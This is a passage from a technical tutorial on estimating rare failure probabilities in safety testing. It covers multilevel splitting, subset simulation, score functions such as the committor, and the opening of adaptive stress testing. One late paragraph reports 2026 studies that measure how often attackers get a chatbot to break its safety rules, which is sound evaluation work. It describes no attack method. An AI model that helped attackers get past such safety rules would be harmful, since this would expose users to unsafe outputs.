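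Very small runs lose accuracy. With ten particles, the distribution of the estimate is strongly skewed, and the median estimate is only about half the true probability. A few large estimates bring the average up to the true value, so someone who looked at three or four such runs would probably conclude that the policy is safer than it is. Bréhier and colleagues still recommend many runs with relatively few particles over a few large ones, because the waiting time grows with $N$. Their advice assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the total number of particles, which in the table is nearly true for 100 particles per run and clearly false for ten.

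Because the estimator is unbiased, its expected value is the same for every choice of $N$, $k$ and score function, so runs with different settings should agree within their confidence intervals. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities*, suggest this check with two score functions. If the intervals don't overlap, either the program has an error or there have been too few runs.

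### Episodes of fixed length

In the usual form of AMS, a trajectory ends when the system either fails or returns to a safe region. Many policy tests have no such region and stop after a fixed time, such as fifty seconds. Lestang and colleagues adapted the method to this case in 2018 under the name trajectory-adaptive multilevel splitting. Every trajectory lasts $T$ steps, and its score is the highest value it reaches. A copy that branches at step $t$ needs $T-t$ new steps, so no replacement takes more than $T$ steps to simulate.

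The proof of unbiasedness also holds for a fixed end time $T$ if the state includes the elapsed time. Bréhier and Lelièvre describe the algorithm for this case and treat reaching $T$ without a failure as entering the safe region. The rest of the algorithm, including the rule for ties, stays the same.

Time also affects how dangerous a state is. Suppose the danger walk had to stop after 60 steps. A particle at level 10 with nine steps left could not fail, since it would need ten rises, while another at level 10 with fifty steps left still could. A score based on the danger level alone would be the same for both, and the algorithm would waste copies on the particle that cannot fail. Bréhier and Lelièvre therefore let the score depend on both time and state.

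Ignoring time is a bigger problem if the failure is a condition at the end of the episode, such as a vehicle finishing outside its lane. Every particle might reach the top score by leaving the lane, then return by time $T$. The last factor of the estimate would then be zero, making the whole estimate zero. Bréhier and Lelièvre avoid this with scores that reach their top value only when the condition holds at the final time. Every particle that reaches the top score has therefore failed, and the last factor is 1.

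### Choosing between fixed and adaptive levels

Neither method has an advantage on bias if the program is correct. Fixed levels are easier to program correctly because they do not depend on the sample and ties cannot corrupt the estimate. They also suit parallel machines without adjustment, since all the trajectories in a stage can run at once. With five stages, the machines wait for one another only four times.

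The main advantage of adaptive levels is that the engineer needs little prior knowledge to use them. On the danger walk with 1,000 particles, AMS has a relative error of 14% without any knowledge of the conditional probabilities, compared with about 200% for the badly placed fixed levels of the previous section. This is usually reason enough to choose adaptive levels for a new policy, whose failure probability may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

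Fixed levels are still better for comparing policies stage by stage, as López did, because adaptive levels differ between runs and between policies. An engineer who doesn't know where to set the fixed levels can choose suitable ones from a short adaptive run and then use them for every policy.

Adaptive levels correct poor spacing but cannot add information that the score lacks. Suppose the score on the danger walk stopped rising at level 8 and jumped to its top value only at failure. AMS would reach 8 easily. After that, every particle that had not failed would tie, and a particle would have to get from 8 to 20 in the last round without further splitting. With 1,000 particles, most runs would return zero, as with the badly placed fixed levels.

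## Subset simulation with Markov chains over disturbance sequences

Subset simulation uses the same product of conditional probabilities as multilevel splitting, but it treats all the disturbances of an episode as one long vector. To make a new trajectory above a level, it slightly changes the numbers in an existing trajectory's vector and runs the whole episode again, rather than restarting the simulator partway through. Au and Beck introduced the method in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) for structures such as tall buildings in earthquakes, and other engineers have since tried it on driving systems.

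### The disturbance sequence as one vector

Beck and Zuev treat failure as a region in the space of all disturbance sequences. An encounter with 300 random pilot commands is a single point in that space, and that point determines the highest score the trajectory reaches. In *Calculation of First Excursion Probabilities by Subset Simulation*, Au and Beck applied subset simulation to failures in which a randomly shaken system's response crosses a limit.

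The method needs the components of the vector to be independent. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, argues that this is no real limitation, because a simulation program always starts from independent random numbers and computes the dependent quantities from them. In the truck test, for example, the spread of the sensor error grows with distance, which depends on earlier errors. The vector can hold independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the simulator can multiply each one by the spread at that moment. On the danger walk, a Gaussian number above 0.43 can stand for a rise, since such a number occurs with probability 1/3.

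### One level of the algorithm

Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_D)$ be the vector of all random inputs, and let $p_0$ be the fraction of trajectories to keep at each level, usually 0.1. With $N$ trajectories per level, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw $N$ vectors from the disturbance model, run their trajectories and record the highest score of each.
2. Rank the trajectories and put the level just below the top fraction $p_0$. With $N=1{,}000$ and $p_0=0.1$, it lies halfway between the 100th and the 101st score.
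3. Keep the vectors above the level as seeds.
4. Starting from each seed, propose a candidate vector by making a small random change to each component separately.
5. Run the candidate's trajectory. If its score is above the level, the candidate becomes the next vector in the chain. Otherwise, count the old vector again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until each chain has $1/p_0$ vectors, including its seed, so that the level again has $N$.
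7. If at least a fraction $p_0$ of these trajectories fail, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

If the algorithm stops at the $m$-th stage, with $N_F$ failures among its $N$ trajectories, the estimate is

$$\hat p = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{N_F}{N}.$$

Step 4 uses the modified Metropolis algorithm. For each component $z_k$, the program draws a new value $\eta$ from a symmetric distribution centred on $z_k$, such as a Gaussian with spread $\sigma$. It accepts $\eta$ with probability $\min\{1,\varphi(\eta)/\varphi(z_k)\}$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density, and otherwise keeps $z_k$.

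This rule preserves the disturbance model. Let $q(\eta\mid z_k)$ be the density of the proposal. The flow of probability from $z_k$ to $\eta$ is then

$$\varphi(z_k)\,q(\eta\mid z_k)\min\Big\{1,\frac{\varphi(\eta)}{\varphi(z_k)}\Big\}=q(\eta\mid z_k)\min\{\varphi(z_k),\varphi(\eta)\}.$$

The right-hand side does not change if $z_k$ and $\eta$ swap places, so equal amounts of probability flow in both directions. Step 5 blocks all moves out of the region above the level, which leaves the flows inside it in balance. The seeds already have the right distribution for that region, so the chains don't need a warm-up period. Dropping the repeated vectors would break this balance and give a wrong estimate.

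Zuev proves that one step preserves the distribution, but the proof that AMS is unbiased does not cover the whole subset simulation algorithm. AMS may use only the part of a trajectory up to the level, while a candidate in subset simulation depends on the entire old vector, including the disturbances after the crossing. The estimate can therefore have a small bias, which shrinks as $N$ grows.

Tied scores cause errors here as well. On the danger walk, about 143 of 1,000 trajectories reach danger level 3 and 67 reach 4, so the 100th and 101st scores are both 3, and no threshold separates exactly a tenth of the trajectories. If the program keeps only those strictly above the threshold but still multiplies by 0.1 each time, its final estimate is about ten times too high. If it also keeps those at the threshold, the estimate is about four times too low. Multiplying by the fraction that actually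 survives fixes both errors, as it does in AMS.

### Changing the components one at a time

The ordinary Metropolis algorithm proposes a change to the whole vector and accepts or rejects it as a unit. It works poorly in high dimensions because its acceptance ratio is a product of $D$ factors. A typical vector of $D = 300$ standard Gaussian numbers has a length of about 17. Adding an independent Gaussian change with standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ to every component gives a vector with a length of about 24, where the density is far lower. The logarithm of the acceptance ratio averages $-D\sigma^2/2 = -150$, so the chain practically never moves.

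Smaller changes restore the acceptance rate but leave the chain close to its seed. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, cite a theorem that the best proposal spread for a vector of $D$ independent Gaussian components, when $D$ is large, is about $2.4/\sqrt{D}$, with 23% of proposals accepted. For 300 components, the spread is 0.14. A chain of ten vectors would make about two successful moves, each changing a disturbance by roughly a seventh of its standard deviation.

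The modified algorithm avoids the product by accepting or rejecting each component separately. With a spread of 1, about 70% of the components change at each step, whether there are three or 3,000. *Rare event simulation in finite-infinite dimensional space* (Au and Patelli, 2016) describes this component-wise chain as the conventional choice.

The spread still matters, because the candidate must also stay above the level. Large changes often push the trajectory back below it, in which case the chain repeats the old vector. Small changes are nearly always accepted but produce near-copies. Zuev and colleagues measured this trade-off on two idealised failure regions with 1,000 components. The best spread fell from level to level, towards 0.3 in one case and 0.4 in the other. For a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and 1,000 samples per level, the best spreads reduced the relative error by about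 a fifth compared with a spread of 1.

The best spread differs from problem to problem and takes a lot of computation to find. Zuev and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the spread so that between 30% and 50% of candidates pass the level. The program may adjust the spread between chains but must keep it constant within each one.

### The error and the correlation factor

Neighbouring vectors in a chain resemble each other, so a level with 1,000 trajectories contains less information than 1,000 independent ones. The squared relative error of one level is

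$$\frac{(1-p_0)(1+\gamma)}{N p_0},\qquad \gamma = 2\sum_{i=1}^{1/p_0-1}(1-i\,p_0)\,\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between two trajectories $i$ steps apart in a chain, measured on whether they pass the next level. The correlation factor $\gamma$ is 0 for independent trajectories. With $p_0=0.1$ it is 9 if the chains never move, because ten identical trajectories count as one.

A failure probability of $10^{-6}$ takes six stages at $p_0=0.1$. The first stage needs 1,000 trajectories. Because the seeds carry over, each of the other five needs 900 new ones, for a total of 5,500. Summing the squared errors of the six stages gives a relative error of $\sqrt{0.054\,(1+\gamma)}$, where $\gamma$ is now an average over the stages.

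| Average $\gamma$ | Independent samples that one level is worth | Relative error with 5,500 trajectories | Direct simulations for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 23% | 18.5 million |
| 3 | 250 | 46% | 4.6 million |
| 9 | 100 | 73% | 1.9 million |

For the truck simulator, 5,500 episodes would take three days on one machine. The 100 chains in each level can run in parallel, so 100 machines would finish in about 45 minutes. Under ideal conditions, AMS would reach an error of 19% with the same number of episodes, slightly lower than that of subset simulation with $\gamma=0$.

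A $\gamma$ of about 3 is realistic for simple problems. Zuev and colleagues ran subset simulation 50 times on a problem with 1,000 random inputs, a flat failure boundary and a failure probability of $10^{-3}$. The estimates had a relative spread of 28%, compared with 16% from the formula for independent samples, which implies a $\gamma$ of nearly 3 at the two levels that used Markov chains. In an example from Zuev's tutorial with two inputs and a failure probability of $10^{-10}$, a single run with 9,100 samples returned $1.58\times10^{-10}$. This 58% error is unsurprising, since the formula gives a relative spread of 60% for ten stages with $\gamma=3$.

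An earthquake example from Zuev and colleagues is closer to a policy test because its inputs arrive one after another. A sequence of 1,001 Gaussian numbers generates 30 seconds of ground motion, which shakes a model of a six-storey steel frame. Failure means that some floor shifts sideways relative to the one below by more than 0.5% of the storey height. Direct simulation with 40,000 runs estimated the failure probability at $8.9\times10^{-3}$. Subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level had a relative error of 20%, again from 50 repetitions. Such a run needs about 2,800 trajectories if $p_0$ is 0.1. Direct simulation with that many would also have had a 20% error, so subset simulation saved nothing for a failure this common.

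Subset simulation saves computation at lower failure probabilities. Zuev compared it with direct estimation on a sum of 1,000 Gaussian inputs, running each method 100 times with equal computation. Both were accurate for failure probabilities above about $10^{-3}$. Below $10^{-5}$, the direct estimates became unreliable, while subset simulation stayed accurate.

Zuev and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed total number of samples, the error is smallest near $p_0=0.2$ and changes little between 0.1 and 0.3. By their formula, the usual value of 0.1 gives an error only 5% larger than the minimum. In AMS, by contrast, it is better to discard few particles at a time. The results differ partly because Zuev and colleagues count $N$ new trajectories at every level, even though the seeds carry over.

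The formula for $\gamma$ can understate the error because it assumes that different chains are independent. Zuev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail, since several seeds can come from the same chain. If the chains hardly move, the 1,000 trajectories above the first level are ten near-copies of each of 100 seeds. The best 100 of them descend from only about ten seeds, and after another level they all descend from one. The table's 73% for $\gamma=9$ would then be far too optimistic. Repeating the whole run, as Zuev and colleagues did, shows the real spread of the estimates. They also derive a Bayesian distribution for the failure probability from a single run, but it treats the samples as independent.

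Even repeated runs can give similar but wrong estimates. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a page in the documentation of an open-source statistics library, warns that the method does not converge to the true probability for certain shapes of the failure boundary. This can happen if the high scores at the early levels lie in one region and most of the failures lie in another. The seeds then all come from the first region, and small changes cannot move a chain to the second.

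### Long episodes and the hybrid with splitting

A slightly different earthquake usually changes a steel frame's movement only slightly, but a small change in the disturbances may change a policy's behavior a lot. If a small change in the fifth second of an aircraft encounter turns a "climb" advisory into a "descend" advisory, the aircraft spends the rest of the encounter on a different path. The commands that brought the other aircraft close in the thirtieth second remain in the vector, but they now apply to a different situation. They will probably no longer bring it close, in which case the candidate falls below the level.

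The problem grows with the length of the episode. If the changes at each step had a 5% chance of diverting the trajectory from its dangerous course, only 8% of candidates would still be on that course after 50 steps. To keep 40% of them, the engineer would have to make the changes small enough to bring the chance below 2% per step, and successive trajectories would then be nearly identical. The component-wise chain solves the problem of dimension in the disturbance model, but small changes can still have large effects in the simulator.

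Splitting avoids this difficulty because it does not change a trajectory's past. *Reliability Estimation for Dynamical Systems Subject to Stochastic Excitation using Subset Simulation* (Ching, Au and Beck, 2004) replaces the Markov chain with splitting, which copies a trajectory when it first reaches a level. This version requires only that the system be causal, meaning that later inputs cannot affect earlier states, and its estimates are unbiased. But all copies of a trajectory still share the state in which it reached the level.

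*Hybrid Subset Simulation Method for Reliability Estimation of Dynamical Systems* (Ching, Beck and Au, 2005) combines the two approaches. The Markov chain changes the disturbances before the crossing, and splitting draws new ones after it. This is valid because, as in AMS, the disturbances after a crossing still follow the unrestricted disturbance model. The candidate only has to reach the level. The hybrid discards the old continuation, so it does not matter if an early change would have made that continuation harmless. The chain also gives the copies different entry states, which splitting alone cannot do.

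In their two examples, Ching, Beck and Au found the hybrid robust to the choice of proposal distribution and levels. But its advantage should shrink at the higher levels of a long episode. If trajectories typically cross a level at step 40 of 50, the chain must still change 40 steps of disturbances without losing the crossing. With the 5% chance per step used above, 13% of candidates would succeed, compared with 8% for the full sequence.

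Au, Ching and Beck (2006), in *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, tested the Markov chain, splitting and hybrid versions on structural problems. All three worked in high dimensions, and using the causal structure of the system saved some computation. Zuev and colleagues, including Au and Beck, later judged that none of the variants offered a "drastic improvement" over the original. Their experience was with structures, though, and the hybrid has more room to improve on the original when a policy switches between discrete actions.

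### Control of the inputs or restarts in mid-episode

The choice between subset simulation and splitting depends largely on what the simulator allows. Subset simulation needs a simulator that accepts a chosen disturbance as its random input at every step. It does not need checkpoints, because every trajectory starts from the beginning, so it suits a commercial policy whose internal memory the engineer cannot save.

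Splitting needs to restart episodes partway through, but it doesn't need control over individual disturbances. After each crossing, it simulates only the rest of the episode, while subset simulation always simulates a whole one. If splitting has to replay every copy from the start, it loses this advantage and the engineer has to control the inputs anyway.

The engineer may not control all the randomness, for example when a planner draws its own random numbers. This need not bias subset simulation, because drawing the hidden numbers afresh for each candidate is a valid proposal, provided that the program keeps the old trajectory's recorded score instead of rerunning it. But each fresh draw can make the candidate diverge from the old trajectory. If all the randomness were hidden, each candidate would be a new direct simulation, and at the sixth stage only about one in 100,000 would pass the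 level.

The Markov chain has an advantage over splitting when the simulator draws some quantities only once, at the start of an episode, such as the weight of the truck's load. Splitting cannot change the load after a crossing, so all copies of a survivor carry the same one, whereas a Markov chain can vary the load along with the other inputs. Au and colleagues therefore restrict the splitting version to systems without such uncertain properties and recommend the original or hybrid version for the rest.

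### A 2025 comparison with multi-fidelity simulation

Another way to save computation is to run most trajectories on a faster, less accurate simulator. Wang, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control*, compared this approach with subset simulation on a five-dimensional system. Each component starts at 1 and drifts towards 0 under random noise, and a failure occurs if any component falls below 0 within one unit of time. The simpler models contain only the first one, two, three or four components, and the three simplest also use a time step twice as long. Wang and colleagues assumed that each sample from the full model takes 500 times as much computation as one from the simplest.

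Their estimator starts from many runs of the simplest model and corrects the result with fewer paired runs, in which two neighbouring models receive the same noise. The average difference between paired runs estimates the simpler model's error. For subset simulation, they set the levels by hand, at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for the lowest component.

Wang and colleagues treated the estimate from $10^8$ direct simulations as the true value and plotted each method's absolute error against the computation it used. Using several time steps or several models gave smaller errors than direct or subset simulation, and combining several time steps with several models gave the smallest error.

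This ranking is weak evidence about rare failures, because the system in the test fails most of the time. Its equations imply a failure probability between 70% and 85%, depending on the time step. Direct simulation can estimate such a probability to within 10% from a few dozen trajectories, so intermediate levels are unnecessary. If the failure probability were one in a million, nearly every paired run would end safely in both models, and the corrections could be about as hard to estimate as the failure probability itself.

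## Choosing the score function that measures severity

A splitting estimate is unbiased for every score function, but the score largely determines how far a single estimate is likely to be from the true value. AMS with 1,000 particles had a relative error of 14% on the danger walk, and a bad enough score could raise that error to several thousand per cent.

### The committor

If $\xi(s)$ is the score of state $s$, a trajectory's score is $\max_t \xi(s_t)$. The state includes the policy's memory, as a checkpoint does. The ideal score is the committor:

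$$h(s)=P(\text{failure}\mid s).$$

The committor is 1 in every failure state and 0 in every state where the episode has ended safely. Everywhere else it satisfies

$$h(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\mid s\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state after the next disturbance. On the danger walk, this recursion gave $h(i)=(2^i-1)/(2^{20}-1)$.

The committor $h$ is the best score because, if it changes continuously, every particle that reaches a level has the same chance of reaching the next, whatever its position and speed. Suppose a particle has just reached the level $h=a$. It will either climb to the next level, $h=b$, or end safely with $h=0$. The recursion keeps the average of $h$ constant from step to step, so if $P$ is the chance of reaching $b$, then $a=Pb+(1-P)\cdot 0$, which gives $P=a/b$ for every particle at the level. The error term that Glasserman and colleagues derived for differing entry states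 is therefore zero, and only the random error of counting survivors remains.

That remaining error gives a variance of $-p^2\ln p/N$, the smallest that splitting can reach with many particles. Bréhier and Lelièvre cite an upper limit of $2p(1-p)/N$ for any score, which is twice the variance of $N$ direct simulations. For the danger walk with 1,000 particles, this limit corresponds to a relative error of 4,600%, compared with 12% for the committor. A bad score can thus waste all the extra computation that splitting requires, but with many particles it cannot make the estimate much worse than one from $N$ direct simulations.

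AMS only compares scores with one another, so any strictly increasing function of the committor gives the same levels, copies and estimate. On the danger walk, the danger level $i$ therefore works as well as $h(i)$. The scale matters only when an engineer spaces fixed levels evenly along it. Five even steps in $h$ would put the first level at 0.2. A trajectory first exceeds that value at danger level 18, which only about one in 260,000 reaches. For stages to have equal probabilities, the levels must be evenly spaced in $\ln h$, which on the danger walk means nearly equal steps in the danger level.

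Lucente and colleagues point out that the committor contains the information the simulation is meant to provide, because its value at the starting state is the failure probability. Engineers therefore look for a score that ranks states in roughly the same order as the committor.

### Time left in an episode of fixed length

If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the committor depends on the number of steps left, $n$. The recursion becomes $h(s,n)=\mathbb{E}[h(s',n-1)]$, and $h(s,0)$ is 0 for any state that has not failed.

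On the danger walk, the probability of failure from level 10 is $1.7\times10^{-5}$ with 10 steps left, $3.2\times10^{-4}$ with 20, $6.2\times10^{-4}$ with 30 and $9.8\times10^{-4}$ with no step limit. A particle at level 9 with 30 steps left is about 15 times as likely to fail as one at level 10 with 10 steps left, although its danger level is lower.

Bréhier and Lelièvre tested a score that ignores time on a quantity that random noise pushes around while a restoring force pulls it back towards 0. They estimated the probability that the quantity exceeds 3.2 at the final time, which is $3.0\times10^{-6}$. They ran AMS 10,000 times with 100 particles, using the quantity itself as the score. In 25% of the runs with episodes of 4 time units, and 57% of those with episodes of 8, no particle was still above 3.2 at the end, so the estimate was zero.

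They then tried a score that includes time. Below the threshold, the score is the quantity minus the threshold. Above it, the score is the fraction of the episode that has passed, so trajectories rank higher the later they are above the threshold. No run returned zero with this score, but the relative error in the longer episodes fell only from about 160% to 135%, whereas the committor would have given about 36%.

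The new score still puts many states in the wrong order. A trajectory at 3.3 after one time unit scores higher than one at 3.1 with a tenth of a unit left, because only 3.3 is above the threshold. But the trajectory at 3.3 has seven units left in which to fall back, so its chance of ending above 3.2 is about three in a million, compared with about 10% for the one at 3.1. Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest a threshold that rises during the episode, which could correct some of these cases.

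An imperfect score also raises the variance further above the optimum as failures become rarer. In another of their tests, on a freely diffusing quantity with 1,000 particles, the variance was 4.5 times the optimum at a probability of $1.6\times10^{-4}$, 19 times at $1.8\times10^{-7}$ and about 380 times at $3\times10^{-13}$. An engineer who checks a score on a common failure, where direct simulation can confirm the result, may therefore overestimate how well it will work on a rare one.

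### Four hand-made scores

Engineers usually build a score from a physical quantity. The simplest is the distance between two vehicles. Time to collision is that distance divided by the closing speed. Predicted closest approach is the distance at which two vehicles would pass if both kept their current velocities.

A more general choice starts from a safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. An example is "the aircraft are always more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically". The score is the requirement's robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies it. Each inequality has a margin, "or" takes the larger of two margins, "and" takes the smaller, "always" takes the smallest over time and "eventually" takes the largest. Negative robustness means the trajectory violated the requirement.

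Each of these scores puts some pairs of states in the wrong order.

| Score | State that appears more dangerous | State that is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Cars 5 m apart, separating at 10 m/s | Cars 50 m apart, closing at 25 m/s |
| Time to collision | Cars 100 m apart, closing at 10 m/s (10 seconds) | Cars 3 m apart, both travelling at 30 m/s (infinite) |
| Predicted closest approach | Aircraft 20 miles apart, heading for the same point (0 feet) | Aircraft 700 feet apart at the same altitude, on parallel courses (700 feet) |
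| Robustness of the aircraft requirement | Aircraft 600 feet apart horizontally and 2,500 feet vertically, in level flight (2,400 feet) | Aircraft 3,000 feet apart at the same altitude, closing head-on (2,500 feet) |

The harm done by a score that ranks states in the wrong order depends on where splitting copies trajectories. If the score is distance, splitting copies a trajectory when the cars first come within a certain range, so they are usually still approaching each other. Cars that are moving apart cause errors mainly when an episode begins with them close together. For example, if an episode begins with another car cutting in 5 metres ahead and then pulling away, the trajectory has a high score from its first step and survives many rounds, although it is harmless.

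Time to collision accounts for closing speed but can change too abruptly. If the front car in the table brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car doesn't react, they collide after about 0.9 seconds. In a simulator with one-second steps, the score goes from its lowest value to failure in a single step, so there is no intermediate level at which to make copies.

A score based on predicted closest approach can reach its maximum too early. If two aircraft start on a collision course, the predicted distance is already below 500 feet at the first step. When every encounter starts this way, all the particles exceed the final threshold immediately, and AMS stops before copying any of them. The estimate then consists only of its last factor, which is equivalent to direct simulation.

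The robustness score in the table gives the wrong order because it compares horizontal and vertical feet directly. Dividing each margin by its own limit corrects the order, giving 24 for the aircraft in level flight and 5 for the pair closing head-on. Scaling does not fix the score for requirements with deadlines. Suppose a network must bring its delay below 100 milliseconds at least once in every five seconds. One network normally runs at 50 milliseconds but has been at 150 for the last 4.9 seconds. Every complete five-second window so far contains a delay of 50, so the robustness is still 50, even though the network is a tenth of a second from failure. Another network that runs steadily at 90 has a robustness of 10 and so appears more dangerous. López's score puts the two networks in the right order because it includes the time already spent above the limit.

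None of the three geometric scores accounts for what the policy is about to do. Two encounters may have the same positions and velocities, but if the pilot is about to respond to a "climb" advisory in one and the software has issued no advisory in the other, the chance of an NMAC may differ greatly. The miss distance in the reward of adaptive stress testing can have similar faults, and some searches omit it.

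Even a carefully chosen variable may leave out most of the relevant information. Lucente and colleagues studied a six-variable model of the atmosphere that switches between two stable wind patterns. They took the variable in which the patterns differ most as the score and computed the committor at 10,000 states by running 100 simulations from each. In the middle range of that variable, the committor values split into a high group and a low group, so states with the same score had very different chances of a switch.

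An engineer can run a smaller version of this test on any score. For example, the program could save 20 states at one level and run 50 continuations from each toward the next level, which takes only 1,000 partial trajectories. If every state had the same 10% chance of reaching the next level, the measured fractions would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A much larger spread means that the score omits something important, and comparing the states with high and low fractions may reveal what.

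### A hidden fault

This test cannot reveal a failure that has no intermediate states. Suppose the danger walk also has a hidden fault. At the first step of each encounter, with probability $10^{-6}$, the danger level jumps straight from 1 to 20. Otherwise the walk proceeds as before. The true failure probability is now

$$10^{-6}+9.5\times10^{-7}\approx 1.95\times10^{-6}.$$

An AMS run with 1,000 particles starts with 1,000 complete trajectories, and the chance that any of them contains the fault is about one in a thousand. If none does, the fault cannot appear later, because every copy branches after the first step. About 999 runs in 1,000 therefore estimate only the probability of the ordinary climb, about $9.5\times10^{-7}$, which is roughly half the true probability.

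In the remaining run, one of the first 1,000 trajectories has already failed. It has the top score, so the algorithm never discards it, and its copies are failures too. They gradually replace the other particles, and the estimate comes out at about $10^{-3}$ on average, some 500 times the true value. The average over all runs is still correct:

$$0.999\times 9.5\times10^{-7}+0.001\times10^{-3}\approx 1.95\times10^{-6}.$$

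The relative error is roughly 1,900%, hardly better than the 2,300% of direct simulation with 1,000 trajectories. But an engineer would probably not notice, because if she runs the algorithm 20 times, there is a 98% chance that no run contains the fault. The 20 estimates then agree closely, and their 95% confidence interval extends only about 6% either side of $9.5\times10^{-7}$. Repeating the experiment with a different score would give the same wrong answer. Lucente and colleagues call this apparent bias, because an unbiased method looks biased in any realistic number of runs.

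No score function helps when a fault with probability $10^{-6}$ per trajectory takes the system from an ordinary state to failure in one step. If the engineer knows about the fault, she can force it to occur in one set of trajectories, exclude it from another, and add the two failure probabilities, weighted by $10^{-6}$ and $1-10^{-6}$. If she doesn't know about it, she needs on the order of a million complete trajectories to have a good chance of seeing it.

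A better score can help if the fault develops in stages. Suppose a sensor freezes with probability 1/1,000, and the frozen reading later causes a collision with probability 1/1,000. A score based only on the danger level doesn't change when the sensor freezes, so AMS would probably discard that trajectory with other low-scoring ones. If the score also rises when the sensor freezes, AMS keeps and copies the trajectory.

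### Scores derived from a requirement or a model

Some computer scientists derive the score from a formal description of the failure instead of designing it by hand. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards break the logical property that defines the failure into a chain of weaker properties, each of which must hold before the next one can. For example, a collision during a cut-in might require that the other car enters the lane, then that the truck fails to slow down, then that the gap closes. The score is the number of properties the trajectory has satisfied so far. These levels are easy to interpret, but there may be too few, and one may be far harder to reach than the rest.

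Budde and colleagues instead use the model of the system, working backwards from the failure states to count the smallest number of transitions from each state to failure. On the danger walk, level $i$ is $20-i$ transitions from failure, so this score ranks the states in the same order as the committor.

However, counting transitions does not account for their probabilities. With the hidden fault, the starting state is one transition from failure, so it gets the same score as level 19. All particles begin with this score and no trajectory can exceed it without failing, so AMS again reduces to direct simulation. Counting transitions also requires an explicit model of the states and transitions, which engineers rarely have for a commercial policy in a detailed simulator.

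### Scores learned from simulated trajectories

If the simulator is a black box, an engineer can estimate the committor from recorded trajectories. Lucente and colleagues do this with an analogue Markov chain. For each recorded state, the program finds the 150 most similar recorded states and treats the states that followed them as the possible next states, all equally likely. This defines a Markov chain on the recorded states, so the program can solve the committor recursion directly. For a new state, it averages the committor values at the nearest recorded states.

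They compared this with a simpler estimate that labels each recorded state 1 or 0 according to what happened next and averages the labels of similar states. In a two-variable system, the analogue method's error was two to three times smaller once the data contained at least four of the events, which were switches between two stable conditions. In the six-variable atmosphere model, the error was about ten times smaller with five or more switches. Lucente and colleagues report that, with enough data, the learned committor also made AMS much more precise than a hand-designed score did.

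The method needs at least a few examples of the event, though, and these must cover the different ways it can happen. The two-variable system has two routes between its stable conditions. One recorded switch was not enough to learn the shape of the committor, but two gave a roughly correct picture because they happened to follow different routes. A policy that fails once in a million encounters may provide no examples.

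Researchers can avoid this problem by alternating between simulation and learning. They run AMS with a rough score, learn a better score from the resulting trajectories, and run AMS again. In *Approximating committor functions*, Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) tested such a loop on a particle that moves at random between two valleys in an energy landscape. The route between the valleys is shaped like a Z, so the particle must double back halfway. They trained a small neural network to satisfy the committor equation along short pieces of simulated trajectories. The loop started with data only from around the two valleys and converged after four rounds, with about 60,000 pieces of 400 steps each in the final training set.

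They then ran AMS ten times with 100 particles for each of three scores. The table gives the estimated probability of reaching the far valley before returning.

| Score | Estimate with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Progress along a straight line between the valleys | $(0.3\pm0.7)\times10^{-7}$ |
| Learned committor | $(4.4\pm1.1)\times10^{-7}$ |
| Committor from a numerical solution of the equations | $(5.6\pm1.0)\times10^{-7}$ |

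The straight-line score gave an estimate about 16 times too low, and its interval did not contain the true value. This score falls while the particle doubles back, even though the particle is getting closer to the far valley along the actual route. The learned committor gave a result consistent with the numerical solution. If an engineer tested a vehicle policy with a score like the straight-line one, the policy would look much safer than it is.

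The proof that AMS is unbiased assumes a score fixed in advance, so the program must train the score on earlier runs and leave it unchanged during the final one. An inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, though the estimate may again appear biased if the training data lack one kind of failure.

These tests involved only two to six variables, while the state of a driving simulator can have hundreds once it includes the policy's memory. The analogue method would need a sensible measure of similarity between such states. Pigeon and colleagues' training rule uses the form of the noise in the equations of motion, so it would have to change for a black-box simulator.

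### Severity of language model outputs

A language model's answers have no physical distance to failure that could serve as the score, so researchers who applied subset simulation to these models in 2026 needed another measure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes its score from the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Its estimates of how often attackers get a chatbot to break its safety rules came within 2.6% of reference values on average, although the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. This did not test the method on truly rare failures, because the attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases and the small probabilities came from assuming that as few as one user in a thousand is an attacker. The statistical guarantee limits how far an estimate can exceed the true value, but a safety claim needs a limit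 on underestimation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer itself by its length or repetitiveness. It puts the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments) at 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. In four checks on larger probabilities, the average estimates lay within the 95% intervals of direct simulation. But the prompts were artificial 40-token strings constructed with the help of another language model, so the probabilities do not describe ordinary use. Replacing that model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not correct for the bias from tied scores.

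## Adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely way a policy can fail. It gives control of the disturbances to an adversary, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gains reward when the policy fails and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. The engineer gets a failing trajectory to study. The fraction of episodes that fail does not estimate the failure probability, because the adversary chooses disturbances to cause failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method for ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), because direct simulation would have needed an extremely large number of encounters to produce a useful set of near mid-air collisions.

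### The objective and the reward

AST tries to solve the problem

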